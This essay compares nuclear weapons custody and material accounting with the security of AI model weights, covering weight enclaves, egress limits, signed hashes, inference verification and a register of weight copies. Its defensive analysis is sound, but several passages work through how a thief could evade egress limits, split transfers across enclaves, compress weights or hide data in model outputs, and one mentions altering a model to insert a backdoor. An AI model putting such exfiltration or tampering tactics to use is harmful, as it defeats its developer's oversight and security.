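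The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily decertified 90 people from nuclear duties. One of the seven was the commander of Minot's bomb wing, who had been in the job only since June, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. The wing also lost its certification for some missions. The Air Force checked and accounted for every nuclear weapon in its custody.

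### Missile parts shipped as batteries

While the Air Force was still dealing with the Minot inquiries, it learned that it had also lost track of four classified parts, not warheads, from the nose of the Minuteman III missile. Spencer and colleagues trace the loss to March 2005, when a base in Wyoming returned the parts to a military warehouse in Utah. The base didn't mark the outside of the shipment properly, and the papers were inside. Warehouse staff were supposed to open it, check the contents and send back a signed receipt. They didn't open it, and nobody in Wyoming asked about the missing receipt. Later, when a barcode wouldn't scan, the staff chose a stock number that turned out to belong to a helicopter battery.

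Taiwan had ordered batteries but received sensitive missile components. Donald (2008), in *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan*, dates the shipment to August 1, 2006. The parts arrived that October and November and stayed under Taiwanese military control for about 17 months. Taiwan reported a discrepancy in January 2007, but the US agency responsible for the warehouse didn't resolve it until American officials secured the parts on March 21, 2008.

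An inventory might have revealed the loss sooner, but only if the Air Force had known how many parts to expect. Donald, the admiral who led the investigation, found that the Air Force couldn't give an exact count because its records of parts made, used and discarded were incomplete. His team also learned of another part of the same kind in unclassified storage, again under a battery's stock number.

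In June 2008 the Air Force's secretary and chief of staff resigned over these and other incidents, according to The Black Vault, an archive of government documents.

### Why the checks failed together

Both custody chains failed because people relied on checks that nobody had made. At Minot, the tow driver assumed that the shelter team had read the labels, and the navigator assumed that the ground crews had brought the right missiles. In Utah, the staff who filled Taiwan's order trusted a label that other staff had more or less made up. Raaberg described the scheduling failure at Minot as "too much trust and no verification". More than two people were present at the Minot shelter, so a rule that only required two people to be present would not have prevented the error.

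The checks had also weakened over the years. The Defense Science Board found that crews had begun connecting trailers while others were still inspecting the missiles. This saved time, but a pylon could be ready to leave before anyone had checked it. Minot once marked dummy missiles with orange cones and signs on several sides, but by 2007 it used sheets of paper. The Air Force also allowed bases to store live and dummy missiles in the same shelter.

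The most important procedure lost was probably the formal handover, in which Air Force crews verified serial numbers and signed a custody form each time a bomber weapon changed hands. The Air Force dropped this step for bomber weapons, which normally moved only within the base, but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles, which regularly travel to distant silos. Raaberg found a 1978 transfer form for aircraft weapons that nobody seemed to use. The 2024 manual covers the same form, the Weapons Custody Transfer Document, so the Air Force has evidently revived it.

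A form that required only a signature would probably not have prevented the flight, since the crew chief did sign for the missiles. A form that required each signer to copy the warhead or dummy serial numbers from the missiles would have been much harder to complete without looking at them. An AI developer that ships model weights on a drive could similarly require the recipient to identify the contents independently, since a label can be wrong and two drives can look identical.

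Inspections had given little warning. Minot's bomb wing had passed six nuclear surety inspections since 1996, though it failed one in 2003. But in June 2007 two weapons handlers failed an unannounced test of the payload check. One of them, a sergeant, was still doing the same job two months later, on the team that towed out the live warheads.

The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed transfers with serial numbers and storing live and dummy missiles separately. Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, reports that the board's 2011 follow-up found progress but also serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units.

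## Sealed handling of weight copies

A seal on a warhead container reveals that someone has opened it, but no seal can do this for a file, because reading or copying a file doesn't change it. A developer can still seal a weight copy in a looser sense by keeping it in a guarded part of the network, letting it leave only by approved routes, and ensuring that whoever receives it can tell if anyone has altered it.

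### Weight enclaves

The draft SL5 standard contains probably the most detailed public design for keeping weights in one place. Thiergart and colleagues put one network inside another. The outer network has no internet connection but can link several buildings, including a company's offices. The weight enclaves inside it hold only the machines that need direct access to the weights to train, run, fine-tune or study a model.

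An enclave allows no interactive coding and runs only tested, signed programs. A researcher who wants to find out what a particular group of weights does therefore has to write and test the program in the outer network, where unfinished code may run. The program then runs in the enclave and returns its results through a connection with a fixed speed limit. Similar rules apply to an AI model that does research. The model runs in the enclave, but the experiments it designs run outside, on confined machines with few privileges.

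Each enclave occupies a single site. A developer may build several enclaves but may not link them directly, presumably because a connection fast enough to synchronize two copies of the weights would also be fast enough for someone to steal one. Transfers too large to send under the speed limit must go on encrypted physical media.

This rule makes it hard to train one model at two sites, because each site calculates adjustments to the weights and has to exchange them with the other. A full set of adjustments is roughly as large as the weights. Exchanging a two-terabyte set once a day would take a steady 185 megabits per second, far more than a limit meant to stop theft could allow. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that couriers might carry the updates daily, but they call the idea speculative. They also ask whether a long-distance network link, which might make couriers unnecessary, could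 ever be safe from a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped", which is a little misleading, since code and requests go in and answers come out through a controlled connection. However, the outer network has no external connections, so a model in an enclave can't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues accept this limit because they have in mind a developer whose best models mostly do the company's own research.

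The buildings follow American standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence. They have no windows unless a safety code requires them, no wireless devices, and shielding to stop equipment from leaking radio signals. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the protected material is locked away, or within 5 if it is accessible outside its containers. A server with the weights in memory seems closer to the 5-minute case. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the hardened area need physical protection, such as hardened conduit, even when the traffic is encrypted, which is stricter than the government's rule.

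The inspections are weaker than the physical barriers because the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how much assurance this certificate provides. They also haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack.

### The delivery to Los Alamos

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed security and locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The briefcases held the weights of o3, a reasoning model, for installation on the Venado supercomputer.

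The reporter, Joshua Keating, toured the laboratory in January 2026, eight months after the delivery, so the description of the briefcases is secondhand. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that o3 was running on Venado, but did not say how the weights had arrived. The two accounts also differ slightly on timing. Vox reports that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research and that Venado moved to a secure network in August. The laboratory says that Venado moved earlier that year and ran the model afterward. If Vox is right, the weights may have spent up to three months on a less protected network.

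The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI had little choice about the method. Its use of briefcases is therefore weak evidence about how it usually moves weights.

The delivery had an escort, a locked container and a known destination, as a nuclear movement would. Neither Vox nor the laboratory mentions whether OpenAI had encrypted the drives, whether anyone checked their contents or signed a receipt, or what happened to them afterwards. A complete handover might go as follows:

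1. Two custodians approve the transfer, naming the model version and the destination.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, writes them to a drive, and sends the recipient a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file by another route.
3. Two couriers take the drive in a sealed case. Neither of them has the key.
4. The recipient inspects the seal, calculates the fingerprint from the drive, and signs a receipt only if it matches.
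5. The developer releases the key to hardware that has proved its identity through attestation.
6. Witnesses from both organizations watch someone erase the drive, and each organization records the new copy.

The fourth step guards against the kind of mistake that sent live warheads to Louisiana, because the recipient must read the drive to calculate the fingerprint. A thief who copied the encrypted drive in transit couldn't use the file without the key. An armed escort therefore adds less security for encrypted weights than for a warhead, and protecting the key matters more than protecting the drive.

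Once the weights were on Venado, they were in the laboratory's custody. Scientists at three national laboratories use the model from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT, so they see its answers and don't need access to the weights. Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data off any accessible network, on magnetic tapes that a robot fetches from a shelf. A developer could store unused copies of weights, such as old checkpoints, in the same way.

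### Egress limits

People leaving a plutonium building walk through a portal monitor, a gate that sounds an alarm if it detects radioactive material. An egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave an environment, does a similar job for weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that a file terabytes in size would be trivial to copy for someone with "unthrottled access". An egress limit works because copying such a large file at a capped speed takes a long time.

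A portal monitor detects radiation, so a thief might get past it by shielding the nuclear material. An egress limit restricts how much data can leave, whatever the data contains. Encrypting or disguising stolen weights therefore doesn't help the thief, because it doesn't make them any smaller.

Two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could copy them out in 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take 18.5 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

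The limit also restricts honest use. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens per second for each user, at four bytes per token. Each user then needs 1,600 bits per second, and a given limit can serve this many people at once:

| Limit per second | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Users served at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 4.4 hours | 625,000 |
| 100 megabits | 1.9 days | 62,500 |
| 10 megabits | 18.5 days | 6,250 |
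| 1 megabit | 185 days | 625 |

An egress limit works only if legitimate output is much smaller than the weights. A few thousand researchers reading text meet that condition, but a public service with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to carry off the weights in under three hours. Images and video would require even more bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a developer needs other controls if it doesn't hold. Compression also weakens the limit, because a thief then has fewer bits to send.

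A developer can reduce the legitimate traffic leaving the enclave in several ways. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the enclave can delete the working and send only the answer. If the model writes 19 tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, this cuts the traffic by 95 percent. The enclave can also send summaries instead of raw results, or a plan for an experiment that weaker models outside carry out. The developer can move systems that need a lot of data from the model into the enclave, so that this data never crosses the boundary, but each added system is one more that an attacker could use.

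Under the draft, each developer should choose its own data-rate limit, based on the size of its model, to make theft infeasible within an acceptable time. With a limit of about half a megabit per second, stealing two terabytes would take a full year, and the developer could serve roughly 300 users at once.

A limit on transfer speed doesn't cap the total amount of data that leaves. If honest traffic uses 6 of the 10 megabits per second, a thief can use the other 4 and finish copying the weights in 46 days without ever exceeding the limit. The developer therefore also has to track the total and investigate when it is higher than the work would explain. Thiergart and colleagues include this accounting among their additional measures, along with monitoring for data hidden inside ordinary messages.

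If several enclaves hold the same weights, a thief with a program in two of them could take half the file from each and finish in half the time. With a program in ten, the thief could finish in less than two days instead of 18.5. A developer should therefore set a single limit for all its enclaves combined.

The draft calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it still holds if an attacker takes over the software. Developers should also test the limit. The NIST control behind this requirement calls for regular exfiltration tests, and a developer could run one by asking its own staff to smuggle out a file of random numbers as large as the weights. These measures don't stop someone from leaving with a drive. The approved courier route bypasses the limit by design, so it needs the strictest custody rules.

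### Anthropic's limits since 2025

By May 2025 Anthropic had what it called preliminary egress controls, which limit outbound data, on the environments that hold its weights. Its ASL-3 report describes them as more experimental than the other measures it had introduced. To set the limits, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect intrusions. It expected the limits to fall over time until a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of the network. The limits had evidently not reached that point in 2025.

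The same report said that Anthropic might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks, and that egress limits were a step toward this. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It also postponed its first tests from May to September to work on more ordinary security improvements. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments and planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future".

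Those prototypes mainly measured how much isolation would slow people down. Anthropic says it prioritized other work over the physical security such an environment would need, so it has tested only part of the SL5 idea. It has inventoried the necessary controls and begun to introduce them. Neither the 2025 report nor the roadmap gives the speed the egress limits allow or says whether hardware enforces them, so outsiders can't do the calculation above for Anthropic's own models.

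### Hashes and signatures as seals

Keeping weights in place doesn't show that they are unaltered. An attacker who can't steal a model might alter it, for example so that it writes insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. A common type has 256 bits whatever the file's size, and changing one weight out of a trillion produces a completely different result. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, so an attacker has no practical way to make an altered file that matches the original. A machine would need about 17 minutes to check a two-terabyte file at two gigabytes per second.

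A hash is no use if the attacker can replace it along with the file, so the developer signs the hash with a secret key that the people who store and move the file don't have. Nuclear inspectors similarly keep the record of a seal's markings away from anyone who might open the container.

A signed hash is much harder to forge than a metal seal, but it only detects changes to the data. If a courier copies the drive and then delivers it, the hash still matches. A physical seal on the case might reveal that someone had opened it, and encryption would make the copy useless without the key, so a careful developer would use all three. The hash also can't show that the weights were sound when the developer signed them, so a model that an insider had tampered with during training would still pass the check.

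Checking the file when a server loads it does not stop an attacker who controls the server from later changing the weights in memory or sending some requests to a different model. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a prototype that addresses this by checking that answers come from a specific set of weights. The prototype runs on the company's live systems. Anthropic first called the project "provable inference" but renamed it "inference verification" because a mathematical proof is only one of several ways to get the assurance it wants.

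The company doesn't say which way it chose. One possibility is to rerun a random sample of requests on a trusted machine with the signed weights and compare the answers. If an attacker had altered 1 percent of answers, a random check of 300 would include at least one altered answer about 95 percent of the time. But the checker would have to allow for randomness in how models choose words and for small differences between chips, and an attacker might make changes small enough to fall within that allowance.

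Such a check might also help against theft, though Anthropic describes its aim only as the integrity of the token stream. A thief who smuggles weights out inside the model's answers has to change those answers, so they wouldn't match what the model should have written. The egress limit would then apply to a much narrower channel.

While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic. A signature shows that the tokens were not altered in transit, but not which weights produced them. The signatures have caught one very rare, harmless glitch, which suggests the check can detect small errors but is little evidence of how it would perform against someone trying to evade it.

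### Copies in other companies' buildings

Much of this assumes that the developer controls the building and the network. Anthropic doesn't when Claude runs in the data centers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The controls it requires of such partners include approval for access, integrity checks, logical separation, code review by several people, audit logs, protection against insiders and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Egress limits aren't on the list, which may be incomplete. The omission matters because a cloud company runs its own network, so the developer may need its help to enforce a limit there.

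Users of the forum LessWrong argued over whether Anthropic meets its own security policy. They disagreed largely about whether people at these partners are "sophisticated" insiders, whom the policy excludes. The definition depends on access to "systems that process model weights", and the critic who started the argument pointed out that data center managers and executives at the cloud companies have such access. If they count as sophisticated insiders, the policy excludes some of the people with the strongest motive to take the weights.

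An Anthropic employee answered that the exclusion was meant for people authorized to access the weights, and that most of these people work at Anthropic. On this reading, the policy still applies to a cloud technician who can reach a server but has no permission to read the weights. The employee believed Anthropic was well protected against such people, but didn't know every detail of how it had vetted its partners. The employee couldn't explain, even after asking colleagues, why the policy said "systems" when it meant weights.

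The employee's reading makes the policy more sensible but harder to satisfy, because it requires Anthropic to be highly protected against the technician, and the critic doubted that it was. Another participant objected that being near a machine isn't the same as having access to its data. Amazon, for example, designs its servers so that no employee can read a customer's data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to a typical rack could still extract the weights.

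Both have a point, but about different attacks. Amazon's design should stop an employee who tries to log in. It offers less assurance against a team that opens the machine and attaches equipment to it, as researchers did in the 2025 attacks on protected memory. A lone technician would probably struggle to do this unnoticed, but a team with an executive's backing might manage it because the executive could call off the guards. The critic conceded that only tens of people, not hundreds, might have both motive and opportunity.

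The argument also exposed a problem with the word "authorized". The critic asked whether the head of a cloud company, if authorized, could download Claude to a personal computer without Anthropic treating it as a security incident. The employee said no, because leaving a threat out of the policy's scope doesn't make the theft acceptable. The critic then agreed that permission to access weights is different from permission to move them to a new machine. Nuclear custody routinely makes this distinction. For example, a convoy crew may transport a weapon but not arm it. A policy that stated separately who may run, read and move the weights would be easier to check than one that sorts insiders into basic and sophisticated.

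Anthropic is also building its own data centers. In October 2026 it added their physical security to its roadmap, among goals due by July 2027. Technicians there will still be able to reach the servers, but Anthropic will be able to decide who the technicians are and how to vet them.

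## Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear plants use material accounting to check afterwards whether guards, locks and seals have kept the material in place. Accountants calculate from the records how much material the plant should have, then compare that with the amount staff can find and measure.

Accounting can't stop a theft and may take months to reveal one. In the meantime, staff rely on material control, which means restricting access to the material and monitoring it, for example by requiring signatures for transfers or using alarms that detect material flowing where it shouldn't. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces both accounting and material control at private companies under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material*, usually called Part 74. Part 74 requires the accounting staff to be independent of production, presumably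 because a production manager who is behind schedule would be reluctant to stop work to look for missing material.

### Items and bulk material

Some nuclear material comes as items, which are sealed, numbered objects such as fuel assemblies or closed cans. Staff count the items, read their numbers and check that nobody has opened them. They may also measure the radiation from a few, in case somebody has substituted a dummy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert civilian material to weapons, expects the count to match the records exactly. Any difference calls for an investigation, even if the cause turns out to be a clerical mistake.

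Bulk material is powder, liquid or gas. Staff have to weigh it or measure its volume, then analyze a sample to find out how much is plutonium or uranium. Each measurement has some error. Material also sticks to the equipment and leaves in the waste, so a bulk plant's books almost never balance exactly. They can even show more material than the plant received.

The size of the error depends on what the plant does. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when a plant closes its books:

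| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel | 1% |
| Separate scrap store | 4% |
| Separate waste store | 25% |

These figures date from the 1970s, and the IAEA considers them achievable in normal operation.

### The balance

Accounting works because matter is conserved. If a thief takes a kilogram of plutonium, the plant has a kilogram less, even if no one saw the theft. Plutonium decays, and reactors consume it, but physicists can calculate these losses, and accountants record them as removals.

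The central calculation is:

inventory difference = beginning inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

The first three terms give the amount that should be there, and the last is the amount that staff actually find. The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for". Suppose a factory that makes plutonium fuel closes its books after six months:

| Entry | Amount | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
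| Beginning inventory | 100 kg | 0.30 kg |
| Additions | 500 kg | 0.50 kg |
| Removals | 480 kg | 0.48 kg |
| Ending inventory | 118.5 kg | 0.36 kg |
| Inventory difference | 1.5 kg | 0.84 kg |

The standard error is the typical size of the measurement error. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.30² + 0.50² + 0.48² + 0.36²), or 0.84 kilograms. A scale that always reads slightly high is a worse problem, because its errors are all in the same direction and add up. Part 74 therefore requires plants to estimate such biases and correct for them.

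For most plants with large amounts of weapons-usable material, Part 74 sets two thresholds. The standard error of the inventory difference must stay below 0.1 percent of the active inventory, which is roughly the sum of the four amounts. That sum is about 1,200 kilograms here, so the factory meets the limit of 1.2 kilograms. The factory must also investigate and report any inventory difference that exceeds both three times its standard error and a fixed amount, which is 200 grams for plutonium and 300 grams for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Three standard errors come to 2.5 kilograms here, so a difference of 1.5 kilograms doesn't require an investigation.

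If nothing is missing, random error produces a shortage above the threshold only about once in 700 balances, so the factory will have few false alarms. But a real theft can also go undetected. Part 74's strictest accounting rules start at 2 kilograms of plutonium. If someone stole that much from this factory, the next balance would have only about a 27 percent chance of exceeding the threshold.

### Watching material between inventories

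Part 74 deals with this weakness by also requiring process monitoring. The plant divides its work into small steps and compares what goes into each step with what comes out. Measurement errors are smaller for smaller amounts. If staff can measure a 10-kilogram batch to within 0.5 percent, the error is at most 50 grams, and 2 missing kilograms would be obvious.

The test must have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the sudden loss of 2 kilograms of plutonium, within three working days if the material is directly usable in a weapon and easy to carry off, and within a week otherwise. Staff must also check for repeated small losses, in case someone is taking a little at a time. If the estimated loss is more than 2 kilograms, the plant must normally stop the affected work while it investigates, and must notify the commission within 24 hours.

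Staff check a random sample of sealed items. The sample must be large enough to give a 99 percent chance of detecting missing items that total 2 kilograms of plutonium. Staff have 30 days to check the most attractive material if it is in a vault and three working days if it is elsewhere.

A thief with access to the records could hide a theft by changing them. The IAEA's list of ways to do this includes:

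- overstating how much material went out as waste;
- understating how much arrived;
- borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are there;
- taking so little that the loss disappears into the measurement error.

Part 74 requires enough checks to detect records falsified by any one employee. The checks must also detect collusion between two people, at least where one works in accounting and the other has responsibilities in both accounting and physical security. The rule does not extend to collusion among three people.

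### The IAEA's goals

IAEA inspectors have a harder job than a plant's own accountants, because the possible thief is the government that oversees the plant. Their goals are based on the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. It includes an allowance for losses during manufacture, so it isn't the same as a critical mass. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists how quickly the inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity. The IAEA also estimates how long a government would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

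| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | One month | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg | One month | The same |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months | 1–3 months |
| Uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium | 75 kg | One year | 3–12 months |

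The inspectors could therefore meet their one-month goal for plutonium metal and still be too late. The estimates leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb, which gives the inspectors a little longer. The IAEA may relax the timeliness goals in a country that it has concluded has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

### Why large plants are a problem

A reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an uncertainty of 1 percent has a standard error of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

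If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 percent of years, they have to set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kilograms. A theft of 8 kilograms over the year then raises the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to about 6 percent, so the material balance is practically useless for detecting it. Lowering the threshold enough to give a 95 percent chance of detection would also trigger the alarm in about 94 percent of the years when nothing was missing.

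For a 95 percent chance of detection at the original threshold, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above it, or 3.29 standard errors (263 kilograms) in all. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published this criticism in 1990. According to Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, Miller calculated a figure of 246 kilograms for the plant at Rokkasho in Japan, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own goals at plants of this kind.

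The IAEA used to have a second, easier goal based on what measurements at a given plant could detect, which in effect conceded that measurements could not always meet its main goal. It had dropped the second goal from its criteria by 1991. Lyman suspects this mainly hid an embarrassing number, though some people saw it as a move to a stricter standard.

Part 74 is much stricter than the IAEA's 1 percent figure. It limits the standard error at reprocessing plants to 0.125 percent of active inventory and requires a balance at least every nine months. A plant that processes 8 tonnes a year would take in 6 tonnes in that time and send out about the same, so its standard error would have to stay below 15 kilograms. That is a quarter of what the IAEA's figure implies but still nearly two significant quantities, so better measurement alone doesn't solve the problem.

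The trouble comes mostly from the size of the plant. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a small German plant at Karlsruhe that produced about 300 kilograms of plutonium a year. With the same 1 percent uncertainty, an annual balance there could reliably detect a loss of about 10 kilograms, which is close to the goal.

### Three replies to Miller

Miller pointed out that weekly balances would make losses easier to detect. A plant that handles 8 tonnes a year handles about 154 kilograms a week, so the standard error is about 1.5 kilograms and a sudden loss of 5 kilograms would be detectable. But a full inventory takes about a week because the equipment has to be cleaned out, so no plant could do one every week. Operators instead estimate how much material is inside the equipment while it runs, which the IAEA calls near-real-time accountancy, but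 these estimates also have errors.

Weekly balances also help less against slow theft. A thief who wanted 8 kilograms in a year would need only about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error. If the weekly errors are independent, they add up to about 11 kilograms over the year, and inspectors could reliably detect a total loss of about 36 kilograms. If the errors all come from one badly calibrated instrument, the total error is again 80 kilograms, and the weekly balances don't help detect this theft.

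**Process monitoring.** At Karlsruhe, inspectors followed the liquid levels in 25 tanks on paper charts. Ehinger and Johnson report that inspectors used these charts several times to resolve discrepancies or confirm what the operator had told them. The charts belonged to the operator, but someone faking a transfer would have had to fake several of them consistently. Inspectors also learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, which left out plutonium in undissolved particles. A statistical test can show that the books don't balance, but finding a cause like this required knowledge of the plant.

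**Containment and surveillance.** Seals and cameras can reveal that someone has moved material, even when measurements of it are poor. They are probably the best option for stored material. In a running plant, they can only cover the routes the designers thought of. The IAEA uses them to supplement accounting.

Lyman doubts that these measures have solved the problem, largely because of what happened at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield. In 2001 its operator and the European inspectors described near-real-time accounting there as fully operational. A pipe there later leaked for months before anyone noticed, releasing liquid that contained about 190 kilograms of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The operator said afterwards that its accounting system was not designed to track material in anything like real time.

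However, the accountants found the first sign of the leak in March 2005, when several of the plant's safety indicators weren't working. That was still far too late to meet a one-month goal. Ehinger and Johnson are more optimistic than Lyman about Rokkasho, where the IAEA was involved much earlier than at older plants. Lyman would probably reply that the system there depends on cooperation between the inspectors, the operator and the government, and a government that was diverting plutonium wouldn't cooperate.

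### Explaining a shortage

Even a large inventory difference doesn't show where the material went. By 1994 a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan was missing about 69 kilograms of plutonium. The operator thought powder had stuck to the inside of its equipment, and had built an instrument to measure it. But the instrument's uncertainty was about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the theft of a bomb's worth. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The cleanup cost $100 million, and by November 1996 the shortage was below 10 kilograms. The operator's explanation was evidently right, at least for most of the material, but it took more than two years to confirm.

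Investigators never reached that point at Apollo, Pennsylvania, where the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) processed highly enriched uranium. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission found that the company couldn't account for roughly 100 kilograms, about four significant quantities. The company blamed processing losses, and some uranium had certainly gone into waste and stuck to equipment. Some American intelligence officials came to believe that some of the missing uranium had gone to Israel's weapons program with the help of the company's president, Zalman Shapiro. Shapiro denied this, and prosecutors never charged anyone. According to former officials, the CIA's suspicion drew heavily on traces of highly enriched uranium in samples collected near Dimona, Israel's nuclear site. The company's accounts showed that uranium was missing but couldn't show whether anyone had stolen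 it. Better measurements at the time might have settled the question, but nobody could weigh waste that the company had already thrown away.

The US government has the same difficulty with its own plutonium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) covers everything the government made or acquired up to September 2009:

| Entry | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.7 |
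| Removed (waste, weapons used or tested, decay and other causes) | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Inventory in 2009 | −95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.4 |

A difference of 2.4 tonnes is 300 significant quantities, though it is only about 2 percent of the total. About 1.1 tonnes of the difference is at Hanford in Washington State, and 0.9 tonnes is at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado.

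The department thinks that much of the missing plutonium went into waste that staff measured badly, especially before 1970. The evidence for this is fairly good at Rocky Flats, where records showed 332 kilograms of plutonium in the waste the plant produced between 1954 and 1970, most of which it sent to Idaho for burial. A later study put the figure at 1,101 kilograms. The extra 769 kilograms would explain most of the Rocky Flats shortage. Some of the missing plutonium had never left the plants. Workers recovered 0.4 tonnes while clearing out Rocky Flats and Hanford, which reduced the difference from the 2.8 tonnes in the department's 1996 report to 2.4 tonnes.

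The waste figures are very uncertain. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* estimates that the weapons plants discarded about 12.7 tonnes by 2009, while the department's balance includes only 7.8 tonnes of waste. If the higher figure and the rest of the balance are correct, the government should have had about 92.9 tonnes left in 2009. It had 95.4, which would be a surplus of 2.5 tonnes instead of a shortage. So either the waste estimate is too high or the plants produced more than they recorded. With errors of this size, the national accounts are too imprecise to rule out the theft of a few kilograms since 1944, although nothing in them suggests a theft.

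## Keeping a register of every weight copy

A developer can keep a register of its weight copies much as a nuclear plant accounts for its plutonium, but the register won't reveal that someone has stolen the weights by copying them.

### What the balance misses

Suppose a developer begins the month with 12 registered copies of a model. Staff make 3 more and destroy 2, so there should be 13. They check every place listed in the register and find 13, so the inventory difference is 12 + 3 − 2 − 13, or zero.

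If an engineer also copied one of the 13 onto a private drive, staff would still find 13 and the difference would still be zero. The balance works for plutonium because any material taken reduces the amount left, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

The balance can still reveal a missing copy. If the register lists 13 copies and staff find only 12, a drive may have been lost, or someone may have deleted a file without recording it. If they find 14, the difference is −1, so somebody made a copy without registering it. At a plutonium plant, a small surplus is usually measurement error. For weights, it is probably the most valuable result the balance can produce, because the extra copy is still on the company's machines and staff can find out who made it. Staff can't search an engineer's private drive, so the balance would miss a copy kept there.

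One known leak fits this pattern. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2024 an anonymous user published a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It turned out to be a proprietary model that its developer had shared privately with early users. A register could have listed every copy those users held, and every listed copy would presumably still have been in place after the leak.

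### Where files are easier than plutonium

In other ways, weights are much easier to account for than nuclear material. A hash identifies a file exactly, and counting files involves no measurement error. A developer can therefore investigate every discrepancy, as nuclear inspectors do with sealed items, without first asking whether it is noise.

Counting the copies is also quick. One machine can hash a two-terabyte file in 17 minutes, so it could hash all 13 copies in less than four hours while the model kept serving users. A full plutonium inventory takes about a week. The software that makes a copy can record it in the same operation, so nobody has to remember to fill in a form.

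### What should count as a copy

Deciding what to count is harder. A thief may not need a complete set of the weights, so a register that lists only complete sets could miss copies that matter. RAND advises developers to assume that someone could keep only 4 bits of each weight and still have a good model. It also says that a quarter of the weights might be dangerous in some designs, but doubts that 1 percent would be of much use.

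In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small language model about 16-fold. After retraining with about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training used, the model's accuracy on a standard knowledge test was only 1.6 percent lower. They also suggest that a much larger model might shrink 160-fold, but they extrapolated this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test the compressed model's answers. Even 16-fold compression would turn two terabytes into 125 gigabytes, so a search for two-terabyte files would miss the copy.

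A hash can't link a modified copy of a model's weights to the original, because changing the weights changes the hash. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists six common ways of changing them, including fine-tuning, compression and merging with another model.

A better definition would be based on what someone could do with the data. A weight copy would then be any data made from a model's weights that lets someone run the model, or something close to it, for a small fraction of what it cost to train. Here is how that works in the awkward cases:

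| Case | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted backup | Yes | Anyone who obtains the key can run the model |
| Checkpoint | Yes, except very early in training | It works even if later training improved the model |
| Weights spread over eight chips | Yes, as one copy | The chips hold one set between them |
| One of those eight parts | Not alone, but the register should list it | Someone could collect the others |
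| Temporary cache | Yes, if it holds enough of the model | Someone could read it before the software clears it |
| Compressed or pruned version | Yes | It does nearly the same work |
| Fine-tuned or merged version | Yes, as a descendant of the original | Most of the training cost is still in it |
| Adapter, a small file of adjustments to a model | No | It is useless without the original |
| Distilled model, trained on another model's answers | No | Nobody needs the weights to make one |

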